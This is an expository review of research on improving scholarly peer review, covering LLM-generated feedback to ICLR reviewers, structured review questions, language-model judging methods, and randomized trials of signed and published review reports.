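Scores can also contradict each other. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), about NeurIPS under its earlier name, found 349 inconsistencies in the ratings of 176 reviewers in one check. It suggests that either the reviewers were careless or the criteria on the form couldn't express what they thought. In the second case, adding more criterion scores would not reveal the reviewers' actual reasons, because the form has no place for them.

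### A language model comments on 19,000 reviews

One way to improve free comments is to give reviewers feedback on them before the authors see them. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tried this at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read it and the paper and posted private suggestions. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It didn't see the reviewer's scores and wasn't meant to suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

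| Measure | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised the text | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average change in length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Changed at least one score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Changed at least one score during the discussion with authors | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% is a share of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, because some selected reviews needed none. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback.

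The text of the reviews changed much more than the verdicts. Feedback led about one extra reviewer in 170 to change a score before the authors replied. Neither the average score change nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups. The experimenters put a third of the papers in the group without feedback, so the 1.5-point difference in acceptance rate has a margin of error of nearly two points. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect and with a rise of about three points.

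Even with an unchanged acceptance rate, some papers could have gained a place while others lost one. The score changes are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that the feedback changed few decisions.

Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to the most responsive reviewers. The padding experiment by Goldberg and colleagues showed that raters also tend to reward length.

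Three of the examples that Thakkar and colleagues print show how differently a comment can become more specific:

- One reviewer had called an assumption strong. After feedback, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that also analyze the case without it, which an editor can check.
- Another wrote that the paper tested its method on too few visual tasks. The revised comment adds two questions copied word for word from the suggestion.
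- A third had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper appeared to report results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead.

In the first example, the reviewer seems to have looked further into the problem. In the second, the review now contains reasoning that the reviewer didn't produce and that may have had nothing to do with the score. In the third, the original objection no longer held, and the reviewer replaced it with a similar one.

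Misreadings like the one about Llama are the errors most likely to make a verdict wrong, but the system rarely commented on them. It had to be certain and quote the relevant passage, so most of its suggestions were about vagueness. A system that corrected more misreadings might change more scores.

### Nine set questions in 23 journals

In August 2022 the publisher Elsevier added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals. The questions covered aims, methods, statistics, tables, conclusions, strengths, limitations, structure and language. Malički and Mehmani (2024), in *Structured peer review*, studied two reports on each of 107 manuscripts from 23 of these journals.

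The two reviewers made the same recommendation on 41% of the manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals in 2019 to 2021. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0275) but is only about eleven manuscripts. The pilot wasn't randomized, and the earlier figure may come from a different mix of manuscripts and reviewers, so Malički and Mehmani ask for further studies before anyone credits the questions with the improvement.

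Reviewers often disagreed on individual questions. Agreement was highest on whether the structure or writing needed work (72%) and lowest on the statistics (52%) and on whether the data supported the conclusions (53%). These figures overstate agreement in one respect, because two reviewers who both answered yes counted as agreeing even if they suggested different changes. Reviewers agreed 58% of the time on the question about language editing, which allowed only yes or no, but two reviewers who answered at random, with the same tendency to say yes, would agree at least half the time.

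A common objection to set questions is that reviewers will answer them by rote, and the pilot gives this some support. The questions were optional and 92% of reviewers answered all nine, but the answers were short. They were longest on whether others could replicate the study, with a median of 27 words. A reviewer who writes "yes" under statistics may have checked every test or none of them, and Malički and Mehmani didn't assess whether the answers were correct.

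Free comments have the same problem in a less visible form. In 105 of the 214 reports, the reviewer also pasted in what looked like a traditional review. These reviews had a median length of 482 words but covered a median of only four of the nine topics. If a traditional review doesn't mention the statistics, the editor can't tell whether the reviewer found them sound or never looked. A reviewer who answers "yes" may be no better informed, but has made a claim that someone can later show to be wrong.

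Malički and Mehmani propose multiple-choice answers, including "beyond my expertise", with a text box for reviewers who answer no. This spares reviewers from writing a paragraph when nothing is wrong, but it also gives tired reviewers an incentive to find no fault, because that is the quickest way to complete the form. They also suggest showing reviewers the questions before they read the manuscript. The pasted reviews suggest that many reviewers in the pilot had finished their assessment before they answered the questions. If so, the questions could add to the report but were unlikely to change the recommendation.

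### Criterion scores and quotations

Developers can test these forms much more cheaply on language-model judges. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models score texts that people had already scored. Their method, RULERS, turns the scoring instructions into a fixed checklist. For each text, the judge marks every item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites supporting passages, which a program checks against the text where it can. A statistical step, fitted on 200 human-scored texts, then converts the marks to the human scale.

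The table shows agreement with the human scores when the judge was GPT-4o mini, an older model. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Form | Essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| A score for each criterion | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
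| Checklist | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| One overall score, adjusted to the human scale | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without quotations | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Splitting the judgment into parts didn't reliably help. Scoring each criterion separately beat giving one overall score on three of the four tasks but did very badly on summaries, and the ordinary checklist was clearly better only on text written from data. Adjusting to the human scale accounts for part of RULERS's advantage, but a large gap remains on both kinds of essay.

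Quotations contributed little to the agreement. Removing them lowered it on all four tasks by 0.02 to 0.05, less than two standard errors in each case. Their main benefit is that a reader can look up the passage behind a mark.

### Proof-Before-Preference

RULERS still lets the judge mark an item and find a quotation for it in the same step. A method called Proof-Before-Preference separates the two. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed it for judges that compare two summaries of a document. It has four steps:

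1. The judge writes a note on each summary for each of four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) and quotes or cites the passages that support it. It gives no scores and no verdict.
2. The notes are locked, so the judge can't revise them later.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The four scores are added with equal weights. The summary with the higher total wins, and the judge writes one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

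For example, if one summary scores 4, 3, 4 and 5 and the other scores 4, 4, 3 and 5, both total 16 and the result is a tie. The judge can't pick the first because it "reads better" unless a note on fluency supports a higher score.

Tapwal and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 summaries from material on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. They first compared language-model summaries with summaries from older programs that extract sentences. The judges preferred the language model at least 97% of the time, which left little room for irrelevant details to change their choices. For most experiments, the researchers therefore had one model write two versions of the same summary. Two people each compared the summaries for 100 documents, and one called 94 of the pairs ties while the other called 92 ties.

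The experimenters then labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. One condition used supposedly true labels, another swapped them, and a third replaced them with an uninformative badge. One model had written both summaries, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them.

The experiment compared Proof-Before-Preference with two prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and the other also named the four criteria. The table averages the results for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. "First" is the share of verdicts that favored the summary marked as a language model's in the "true" labels.

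| Labels | Plain: tie | Plain: first | Criteria: tie | Criteria: first | Proof-Before-Preference: tie | Proof-Before-Preference: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% | 76% | 14% | 89% | 5% |
| "True" | 0% | 92% | 14% | 79% | 89% | 6% |
| Swapped | 0% | 86% | 14% | 78% | 89% | 6% |
| Uninformative | 0% | 76% | 16% | 58% | 89% | 6% |

Without labels, judges with the criteria prompt recognized most of the ties, but with any kind of label they recognized only about one in seven. Proof-Before-Preference gave almost the same results in every condition. In a further test, when the experimenters showed swapped labels and then corrected them, judges with the plain and criteria prompts changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, and judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed 5% to 22%.

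When the labels were swapped, a judge that relied on them should have switched to the second summary, but most judges with the plain and criteria prompts still chose the first. Perhaps the presence of labels affected the judges' choices, whatever the labels' content.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of locking the notes. Tapwal and colleagues describe the plain judges as forced to pick a side, although the plain prompt they print allows a tie. They also describe the criteria method as writing notes and scores before the verdict, but under the printed prompt the judge gives only a verdict followed by an explanation. They report no confidence intervals.

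A larger problem is that a tie was the right answer for almost every pair, so this test, like SAGE, would reward a judge that always declared a tie. Proof-Before-Preference also makes ties likely by adding up whole-number scores for nearly identical texts. To find out whether locked notes improve verdicts, we need pairs in which one text is better.

### Locked notes when one answer is better

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, ran such a test on 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged every pair in both orders and in four formats, for a total of 24,000 judgments. In the locked format, the first request told the model to record evidence without choosing a winner. The second request asked for the verdict and gave the model only that record.

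| Format | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Verdict changed with answer order, Claude | Verdict changed with answer order, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Evidence and verdict in one request | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
| Evidence locked, answers hidden | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Answers assessed separately, then locked | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

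Asking for evidence in the same request as the verdict made no significant difference. Both models were already reasoning before their visible output, so asking for evidence may have changed only what a reader saw. Locking the evidence and hiding the answers lowered agreement by four to six points and made the verdict depend more on the order of the answers. With Claude, it also took more than three times as much generated text as a plain comparison.

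The earlier formula for reasons-first judging suggests why. Under a strict lock, the verdict v depends only on the notes r, and the original material x no longer appears in the last term:

P(v | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(v | r)

Both irrelevant labels and relevant information can now affect the verdict only through the notes. If the notes leave out a factual error in answer A, the model that gives the verdict can't go back and find it. Singh's data fit this account. The consideration that decided the matter for people appeared in 72% of Claude's explanations when it gave evidence and verdict together, and in 65% when the evidence was locked before the verdict. However, another model coded the explanations, and no person checked its coding.

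Singh points out that the locked format changes several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the loss. Ties may also account for part of it. Every pair had a human winner, so any tie counted as a disagreement, and Tapwal and colleagues' results suggest that locked notes may encourage ties.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their judges saw different material. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print tells the judge to rely on the notes but leaves the document and both summaries in view, whereas Singh removed the answers. Singh recommends keeping the record for later review and letting the final judge see both the record and the answers. That would preserve most of the record's value for outsiders without the loss in agreement, though irrelevant labels could then influence the verdict directly again.

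### Why the text moves more easily than the verdict

At ICLR, reviewers had chosen their scores before any suggestions arrived. Many of the Elsevier reviewers had apparently written their reviews before they reached the set questions. In both cases, reviewers were asked for better reasons when they already had a verdict to defend, and they mostly just wrote more. Singh's judges changed their verdicts when the format controlled what they could see while deciding, and the new verdicts were worse.

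A more favorable reading of the ICLR result is that most reviewers may have had good grounds for their scores but explained them badly. Clearer comments would then help the authors without giving reviewers a reason to change their scores. The trial can't distinguish this from reviewers defending mistaken scores, because nobody knows which scores were mistaken.

A journal could test the effect of timing by randomly assigning some reviewers a form that locks the recommendation field until they have answered the questions and quoted the relevant passages. Liu's judges had to write before they could decide, and their results suggest that this might reduce the influence of irrelevant details. Because a reviewer can form an opinion while reading the abstract, before opening the form, the trial would have to give reviewers the questions along with the manuscript.

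## Telling reviewers that their reports will be published

A journal can also keep the same form and change only what it tells reviewers about who will read their reports. If the audience premise is right, reviewers should study the paper more carefully when they expect to be named or expect strangers to read their reports. Two medical journals tested this in three randomized trials around 2000.

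### Signing reports for the author

In early 1998 the *BMJ* chose two reviewers for each of 125 consecutive papers that it was sending out for review. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) picked one of the two at random, and the journal asked that reviewer to agree to be named to the author. The other stayed anonymous. Because both reviewers read the same paper, differences between papers couldn't distort the comparison. Two editors graded each review on the Review Quality Instrument without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named. The author also graded both reviews, from copies without names and before learning the journal's decision.

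The journal got two reviews and two editors' grades for each of 113 papers. Anonymous reviewers received an average grade of 3.06 and named reviewers 3.09. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of naming reviewers, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, runs from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.19. Authors gave named reviewers slightly higher marks on all seven questions, but the difference was significant only on the question about backing up comments with examples. The two groups spent about the same time on their reviews.

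All the reviewers knew they were in a study, so even the anonymous ones may have felt watched, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Van Rooyen and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they don't know whether it happened. An earlier *BMJ* trial that included reviewers who didn't know they were being studied showed no sign of this effect.

The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published a similar trial in 2000. It first asked the 322 reviewers on its database to take part, which meant accepting that authors might learn their names. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that 245 (76%) agreed. Over the next 18 months, the journal randomly assigned each review by these reviewers to be signed or unsigned, so the same person could write both kinds. 135 reviewers returned 358 reports, and two trainee editors graded them without knowing which were signed. Signed reports averaged 3.35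 and unsigned ones 3.14, a gain of 0.21 with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39. Signed reports were also more courteous.

### Publishing reports that reviewers already signed

Neither of these trials involved publication, because only the author learned the reviewer's name. After its 1999 trial the *BMJ* made signed reviews its normal practice, which allowed van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) to study publication separately. Reviewers in both groups signed their reports, which the authors saw. The only difference was that one group was told their signed report might appear on the *BMJ*'s website next to the paper, so any effect would come from the prospect of publication.

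The trial randomized 558 papers between November 1999 and July 2000, with one reviewer for each. Reviewers agreed to take part before they knew their group, and none withdrew after finding out, so the warning didn't change who was in each group. The journal excluded 87 papers, mostly because four reviewers in a row had declined, and analyzed the remaining 471.

| | *BMJ*, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | *BMJ*, 2010 |
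|---|---|---|---|
| What the journal changed | Author learns reviewer's name | Author learns reviewer's name | Signed report may go online |
| Reviews analyzed | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Editors' score, less open group | 3.06 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Editors' score, more open group | 3.09 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| Gain from openness (95% interval) | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.19) | 0.21 (0.03 to 0.39) | 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.17) |
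| Reviewers who did not recommend rejection, less open → more open | 51% → 56% | 67% → 82% | 57% → 62% |
| Extra time reported by the more open group | None to speak of | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |

Warning reviewers about publication made almost no difference to the editors' scores, and authors' scores differed by only 0.06. In one subgroup, papers that the journal later accepted, editors scored the warned reviewers 0.29 higher, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.55. This is weak support for the audience premise. Only accepted papers could have their reports put online, but reviewers didn't know which papers those would be. On papers that the reviewers had recommended accepting, the gain was only 0.10 and not significant. Authors whose papers were accepted gave the two sets of reviews almost identical scores (3.33 and 3.36). With so many subgroups, one such result could easily arise by chance.

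The warning was also fairly weak. The *BMJ* posted nothing for rejected papers. Of the 225 papers in the warned group, it accepted 50 and posted the full review history of 32, so only about one report in seven reached the public. A reviewer who knew how few papers the *BMJ* accepts might not have expected many readers. These reviewers had also already accepted that the author would see their names, and the author is probably the reader most likely to object to a careless report. The trial shows that a chance of publication adds little when reviewers already sign their reports, but not how publication would affect reviewers whose reports would otherwise be anonymous and unpublished.

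### What size of gain is still possible?

A non-significant result might only mean that a trial was too small, so the intervals are more informative than a finding of "no difference". All three intervals end below 0.4 points, the difference that the *BMJ* editors regarded as meaningful, though the psychiatry journal's ends only just below.

The largest gain compatible with the 2010 trial, 0.17, equals a little over one extra point on one of the instrument's seven questions. The average gain at the psychiatry journal equals about a point and a half on one question. The 2010 interval also rules out a loss of more than 0.09, so telling reviewers that their reports would be published didn't noticeably harm the reports either.

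The two trials of signing conflict less than they seem to. One found a significant gain and the other didn't, but the gains differ by only 0.18 points, and sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.24. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomized trials of naming reviewers and found that their quality results varied no more than chance would produce. Naming raised the quality of reports by 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. Scores in these trials had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so the pooled gain is about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, and a true gain of that size would fit both trials.

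There may also be real differences between the journals. Psychiatry reviewers are a smaller community than reviewers in general medicine, so a signed report is more likely to reach someone the reviewer will meet again. Reviewers at the psychiatry journal had also agreed to sign reviews in general, before seeing any paper. They reported spending more time on signed reviews, while reviewers in the 1999 *BMJ* trial did not. But only about half of the psychiatry reviewers reported their times, and Bruce and colleagues rated the psychiatry trial at high risk of bias from missing data.

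Bruce and colleagues left the 2010 trial out of their pooled estimate because reviewers in its comparison group also signed their reports. The estimate therefore measures the effect of naming reviewers, and people who cite it as evidence for publishing reports confuse the two policies. The 2010 trial was the only evidence Bruce and colleagues had on publication.

None of this shows whether the reviewers were right, because the instrument doesn't measure accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a better test, in which 221 reviewers commented on one paper. Bruce and colleagues list that paper as a fabricated manuscript containing errors. Reviewers randomly assigned to have their names shown to the authors were no better at finding the errors than anonymous reviewers.

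### Do named reviewers recommend rejection less often?

At the psychiatry journal, 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones recommended rejection. Randomization should have given the two groups similar papers, so on about 15 papers in every 100, a reviewer would probably have recommended rejection anonymously but not under their own name. If each of these papers had a right answer, one of the two recommendations was wrong.

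The trial can't show whether signing makes verdicts better or worse. A reviewer who has to sign may hesitate to reject a decent paper out of irritation or rivalry, which would make the signed verdict better. But a reviewer who sees a fatal flaw may also ask for revisions anyway, because the author might one day referee the reviewer's grant application. The *Review Quality Instrument* can't distinguish these cases, because a polite and constructive report scores well in both.

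The pooled estimate is in the same direction. Bruce and colleagues estimate that the odds of a reviewer recommending rejection are 0.56 times as high when reviewers are named as when they are anonymous, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.94. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40% of papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27%, with an interval from 18% to 39%. Results varied between trials more than chance would explain, so the effect of naming probably depends on the journal.

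In the 2010 trial, where every reviewer signed, the warning about publication had no significant effect on recommendations (a gap of 4 points in favor of acceptance, with an interval from −5 to 13). Any leniency seems to come mostly from the author knowing who the reviewer is, not from a wider readership. Aczel and colleagues' worry about softened criticism is therefore a stronger objection to open identities than to open reports.

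### Refusals and extra time

In the *BMJ*'s 1999 trial, 35% of reviewers declined to review when asked to be named, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. The confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from 0.2 to 24 points, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. At these rates, an editor who needs 100 reports would have to send about 154 invitations instead of 130. Only nine of the 44 who declined gave opposition to open review as their main reason, though some of the others may have shared that reason but given a more tactful one.

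The 2010 trial gives no randomized evidence that publication puts reviewers off. It is often cited for its refusals, because 568 of the 1,039 reviewers approached (55%) declined, but they did so before anyone told them which group they were in. In the full results, 46% accepted in the group that would be told about publication and 45% in the other.

The invitation described the study, so the possibility of publication may have deterred people in both groups. Of the reviewers the journal invited first, about half declined, compared with 29% in the 1999 trial. That comparison is weak, because the trials ran at different times and the *BMJ* had no record of how many reviewers normally declined. Among those who declined, 45% said they were too busy and 28% never replied.

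Losing reluctant reviewers might not lower the standard of reports. The psychiatry journal also graded 57 reports by reviewers who had refused to join its trial. These averaged 2.78, well below the 3.14 for unsigned reports by reviewers who had agreed. A journal that required signatures would lose some of its weaker reviewers, so its average score would rise even if nobody wrote a better report. Because of this selection effect, comparing journals that require signatures with journals that don't can mislead. Van Rooyen and colleagues mention an older study in which reviewers who chose to sign were more constructive. Signing may have made them so, or people may choose to sign the reports they are proud of.

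The evidence that warned reviewers spend more time is stronger than the evidence that they refuse more often. In the 2010 trial, warned reviewers reported spending 182 minutes on the review and the others 157 minutes, a difference of 25 minutes, or about 16%, with an interval from 3 to 47 minutes. For a journal that handles 1,000 reports a year, this would add roughly 400 hours of unpaid work.

It isn't clear what the reviewers did with the extra minutes. They may have read the paper more closely, as the audience premise predicts, or polished their prose for the public. If they were polishing, they should have spent most of the extra time on papers they wanted accepted, since only those reports might go online. But they reported nearly as much extra time on papers they wanted rejected (18 minutes) as on papers they wanted accepted (22 minutes). Closer reading, on the other hand, should have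 produced better reports, and the editors saw no improvement. The reviewers may also have overestimated their times, which were self-reported, because someone who knows the report may be public might remember having worked harder on it.

### The Elsevier pilot

The *BMJ* reviewers signed their reports in both groups, so we also need evidence from journals that publish reports without requiring names. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) covers five Elsevier journals that did this in a pilot, mainly from November 2014 to 2017. The journals published the reports on every accepted paper as separate, citable documents. Reviewers learned this from the invitation letter and couldn't opt out, but could choose whether to be named.

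The data cover 9,220 submissions and 18,525 completed reviews, far more than in the trials, but the study was not randomized. It compares reviews from before and during the pilot at journals that had agreed to take part, so any other change over those years could be mistaken for an effect of publishing reports.

The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it. The rate had probably started falling before the pilot, as submissions and invitations grew. Bravo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included the year and found that most of the decline followed a yearly trend. The odds of accepting fell by about 11% a year. For female professors, the model's reference group, the pilot changed the odds by a further 2%, which was not significant. The pilot's effect differed significantly only for reviewers with neither a professorship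 nor a doctorate, who became more willing to review.

This adjustment assumes that the background trend was steady. If publication had put reviewers off gradually, as word spread, the model could have counted that decline as part of the trend. To check this, Bravo and colleagues added five similar Elsevier journals that had not joined the pilot, and found that willingness to review had declined there too. That makes a general trend a much more convincing explanation, though the comparison journals were chosen to look similar and may have differed in other ways.

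The pilot had no significant effect on recommendations overall or on how long reviewers took to return their reports. The average return time rose from 28.2 to 30.4 days, but the model's estimate of the pilot's effect was about one day, well within the margin of error. This doesn't contradict the 25 extra minutes reviewers spent on reports at the *BMJ*, because the journals recorded only the total time, which can include three hours of writing and four weeks of waiting.

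The pilot provides much less evidence on quality, because nobody graded the reports. Bravo and colleagues instead scored their tone with software that uses a list of about 2,900 words common in product reviews. The scores hardly changed, but counting positive and negative words doesn't show whether a criticism of a paper's statistics is correct.

Only 8.1% of the reviewers chose to be named. Interviewed in *Lifting the lid on publishing peer review reports* (Tancock, 2019), Flaminio Squazzoni, one of the study's researchers, says that every reviewer who recommended rejection stayed anonymous. Named reports were much more favorable, but reviewers decided whether to be named after finishing the review, so being named can't have caused the favorable verdicts as a required signature might. Someone who read only the signed reports would think the journals had judged the papers more favorably than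 they did.

### Does openness improve the papers?

*Additional experiments required* (Ross-Hellauer and Horbach, 2024) found 52 relevant studies, published between 2017 and May 2022, on open identities and open reports. None reported that reviewers became less willing to accept invitations or slower to finish. Journals use review partly to improve papers before publication, but the paper describes a "dearth" of studies on whether openness helps to control or improve the quality of manuscripts. An abstract of the preprint, *‘Conditional Acceptance’*, reports that the literature review found no study comparing the quality of reviewing under either kind of openness with other systems.

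Later literature reviews can make the evidence look larger than it is. *The academic impact of Open Science* lists eight articles on open identities and review quality, and describes the empirical findings as neutral to positive. Two of the eight are the 1999 *BMJ* trial and the psychiatry trial. Another is a theoretical model in which naming reviewers lowers quality when they compete for status. Its designers call the result "only abstract and highly hypothetical".

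Trials can measure the quality of the papers themselves. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* that gave some papers an extra reviewer, a statistician. Assessors graded the revised manuscripts on a 34-item scale. The extra reviewer raised their quality by 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.98. A checklist for reviewers had no clear effect. These trials involved only about a hundred papers at one journal, and the scale measures how well a paper reports its research, not how good the research is. But a journal could test published reports in the same way, by randomly choosing which papers have their reports published and grading the final versions. Planting some errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would also help.

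### The ethical argument

The *BMJ*'s editors went ahead without evidence of better reviews. Both van Rooyen papers conclude that the ethical arguments for openness outweigh its practical disadvantages. The 1999 paper's main ethical argument is that it seems unjust for anonymous reviewers to judge authors whose names they know. The 2010 paper adds that people now expect to know how decisions that affect them were made and by whom, and that anonymous reviewers have sometimes delayed rivals' work or stolen their ideas.

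If journals owe authors openness anyway, the trials only needed to show that it does no serious harm, and the narrow intervals around zero are reassuring. The *BMJ* wasn't neutral, as most of the researchers worked for it and the 2010 paper states that the journal was committed to opening its reviews as long as quality didn't suffer. But the editors who graded the reports didn't know which group each one came from, and this limits how far that commitment could have influenced the scores.

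Some ethical arguments support signing reports, and others support publishing them. Authors can learn who judged their work from a private signed report, and an anonymous published report is enough to show readers how a journal reached its decision. Someone could therefore support publishing reports and still doubt that reviewers should sign them, particularly since the psychiatry journal's reviewers recommended rejection less often when they signed. Authors have an interest in fair treatment, but patients and doctors, who have no say in whether a reviewer holds back, have an interest in journals rejecting unsound papers.

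The *BMJ* looked for retaliation by sending a yellow card with papers, on which reviewers and authors could report in confidence any harm from open review. It received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small field. People also can't report harm they never discover, such as a grant panel marking them down for a harsh review they wrote.

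## Comparing open and closed reviewing

The randomized trials covered a few hundred papers, and the only trial of publishing reviews used reviewers who already signed their reports. Many journals and conferences have since published their reviews, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of these reports with unpublished ones. But venues and papers were not randomly assigned to open reviewing, so selection effects may bias the comparisons.

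### What OpenReview publishes

Much of the evidence comes from OpenReview, a website that has hosted reviewing for machine-learning conferences since 2013. Reviewers post their reviews there and authors reply underneath. Each conference's organizers choose who can see each document and when. Rao and colleagues describe closed, partially open and fully open policies, which differ in when the public can read the reviews, what happens to rejected papers and who may comment.

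| | Closed | Partially open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ICML, until 2025 | NeurIPS | ICLR |
| Reviews the public can read | None | Those of accepted papers, and of rejected papers if the authors agree | All |
| When the public can read them | Never | After the decisions | After the deadline for reviews, before the decisions |
| Rejected papers | Stay private | Stay private unless the authors agree | Stay online |
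| Public comments | None | After the decisions, under the commenter's name | Before and after the decisions, named or anonymous |

Outside readers can object to an ICLR review while the decision is still open, but they see a NeurIPS review only after the decision, and possibly never if the committee rejects the paper.

### Are ICLR's reviews more accurate?

Rao and colleagues picked one review at random for each accepted paper at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, 4,244 reviews in all, and had the language model GPT-5 assess them. They chose those years because both conferences had finished reviewing before ChatGPT came out, which kept machine-written reviews out of the sample.

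| Measure | ICLR | NeurIPS | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: share of factual statements about the paper that are true | 87.6% | 81.1% | 6.5 (±0.9) |
| Completeness: share of the paper's claims that the review mentions | 48.5% | 46.2% | 2.2 (±1.3) |
| Substantiation: share of criticisms that the reviewer supports | 87.1% | 88.2% | −1.1 (±1.2) |

ICLR reviews contained an average of about 1.2 false statements about the paper, and NeurIPS reviews about 1.7. At least one false statement appeared in 61% of ICLR reviews and 78% of NeurIPS reviews. The difference in substantiation was not statistically significant.

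Correctness is closer to what an editor needs than the Review Quality Instrument is, because it depends on whether the reviewer's statements are true. But it does not measure whether the verdict is right, since a reviewer can describe every experiment accurately and still badly misjudge whether the paper is worth publishing.

Part of the difference in correctness may come from how the two conferences run their discussions. GPT-5 saw the authors' replies but only the latest version of each paper. If a reviewer complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the complaint would look false unless a reply mentioned the addition. ICLR's discussion lasted about six weeks and NeurIPS's two, and ICLR authors replied slightly more often (2.26 replies per review against 2.04). Rao and colleagues acknowledge that ICLR authors may therefore have documented their changes better, which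 would make the same complaints look more accurate.

The comparison also covers only a small difference in openness, because the sample contains only accepted papers and both conferences publish the reviews of those. Rao and colleagues argue that NeurIPS still resembles a closed conference, since a reviewer who expects a rejection may expect no public readers. But many reviewers of accepted papers presumably expected acceptance. For them, the policies differed mainly in timing and in whether strangers could comment before the decision.

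The papers may also differ. In the survey that accompanies the comparison, 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid submitting to fully open conferences, and some explained that they hold back papers they consider unfinished. If ICLR therefore receives fewer half-finished papers, openness makes its reviewers' job easier by changing what authors submit.

GPT-5's grades are also rough. Two people graded ten of the reviews, and their correctness scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.38 and 0.41, and with each other's at 0.43. For substantiation, Rao and colleagues also compared GPT-5's scores with other researchers' annotations of 110 reviews, and the correlation was only 0.17. The model may be unable to detect a difference in substantiation. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of reviews, but an error that affects one conference more than the other, like the one about added experiments,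 does not.

### What reviewers say about public readers

The survey went out in August 2025 to people who had taken part in ICLR 2025, and 2,385 completed it. Of these, 89% wanted conferences to publish at least the reviews of accepted papers, and 33% wanted all reviews published. Only 27% wanted conferences to release rejected papers.

When a conference might publish their review, 48% of respondents said they feel a stronger incentive to write a good one, and 15% disagreed. This is consistent with the extra 25 minutes that the *BMJ* reviewers said they spent, though their reports did not visibly improve. About 80% said openness doesn't change how critical they are, 12% said it makes them more critical and 6% said less. But among reviewers who strongly feared being identified, 26% said they become less critical and 17% said more.

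People may underestimate their own caution. Rao and colleagues cite a 2017 survey across many fields in which 46% of respondents thought publishing reports would make reviewers less likely to criticize strongly. That question was about reviewers in general, and people may find it easier to say that others soften their criticism than that they do so themselves.

Selection affects the survey too. Rao and colleagues estimate that about 11% of reviewers and 6% of authors responded. People with strong views are more likely to answer. Researchers who refuse to take any part in a fully open conference would not have received the invitation, so support for openness may be lower among researchers as a whole than in the survey.

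### Longer reports at medical journals

*Comparison of Content in Published and Unpublished Peer Review Reports*, by Álvarez-García, Garcia-Costa and colleagues, is the largest comparison of published and unpublished reports. It covers 233 Elsevier and Springer Nature medical journals between 2016 and 2021. Software sorted the sentences of 40,844 published and 117,250 unpublished reports into eight types, such as criticism or suggestions. The median published report had 22 sentences and the median unpublished one 17. The difference was largest for sentences that suggest improvements.

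The journal version, *Published peer review reports have higher informative content than unpublished reports* (Álvarez-García, García-Costa and colleagues, 2026), lists 140,844 published reports, exactly 100,000 more than the earlier version, and the same number of unpublished ones. Either the sample grew or one of the figures contains a typing error. The findings are in the same direction in both versions.

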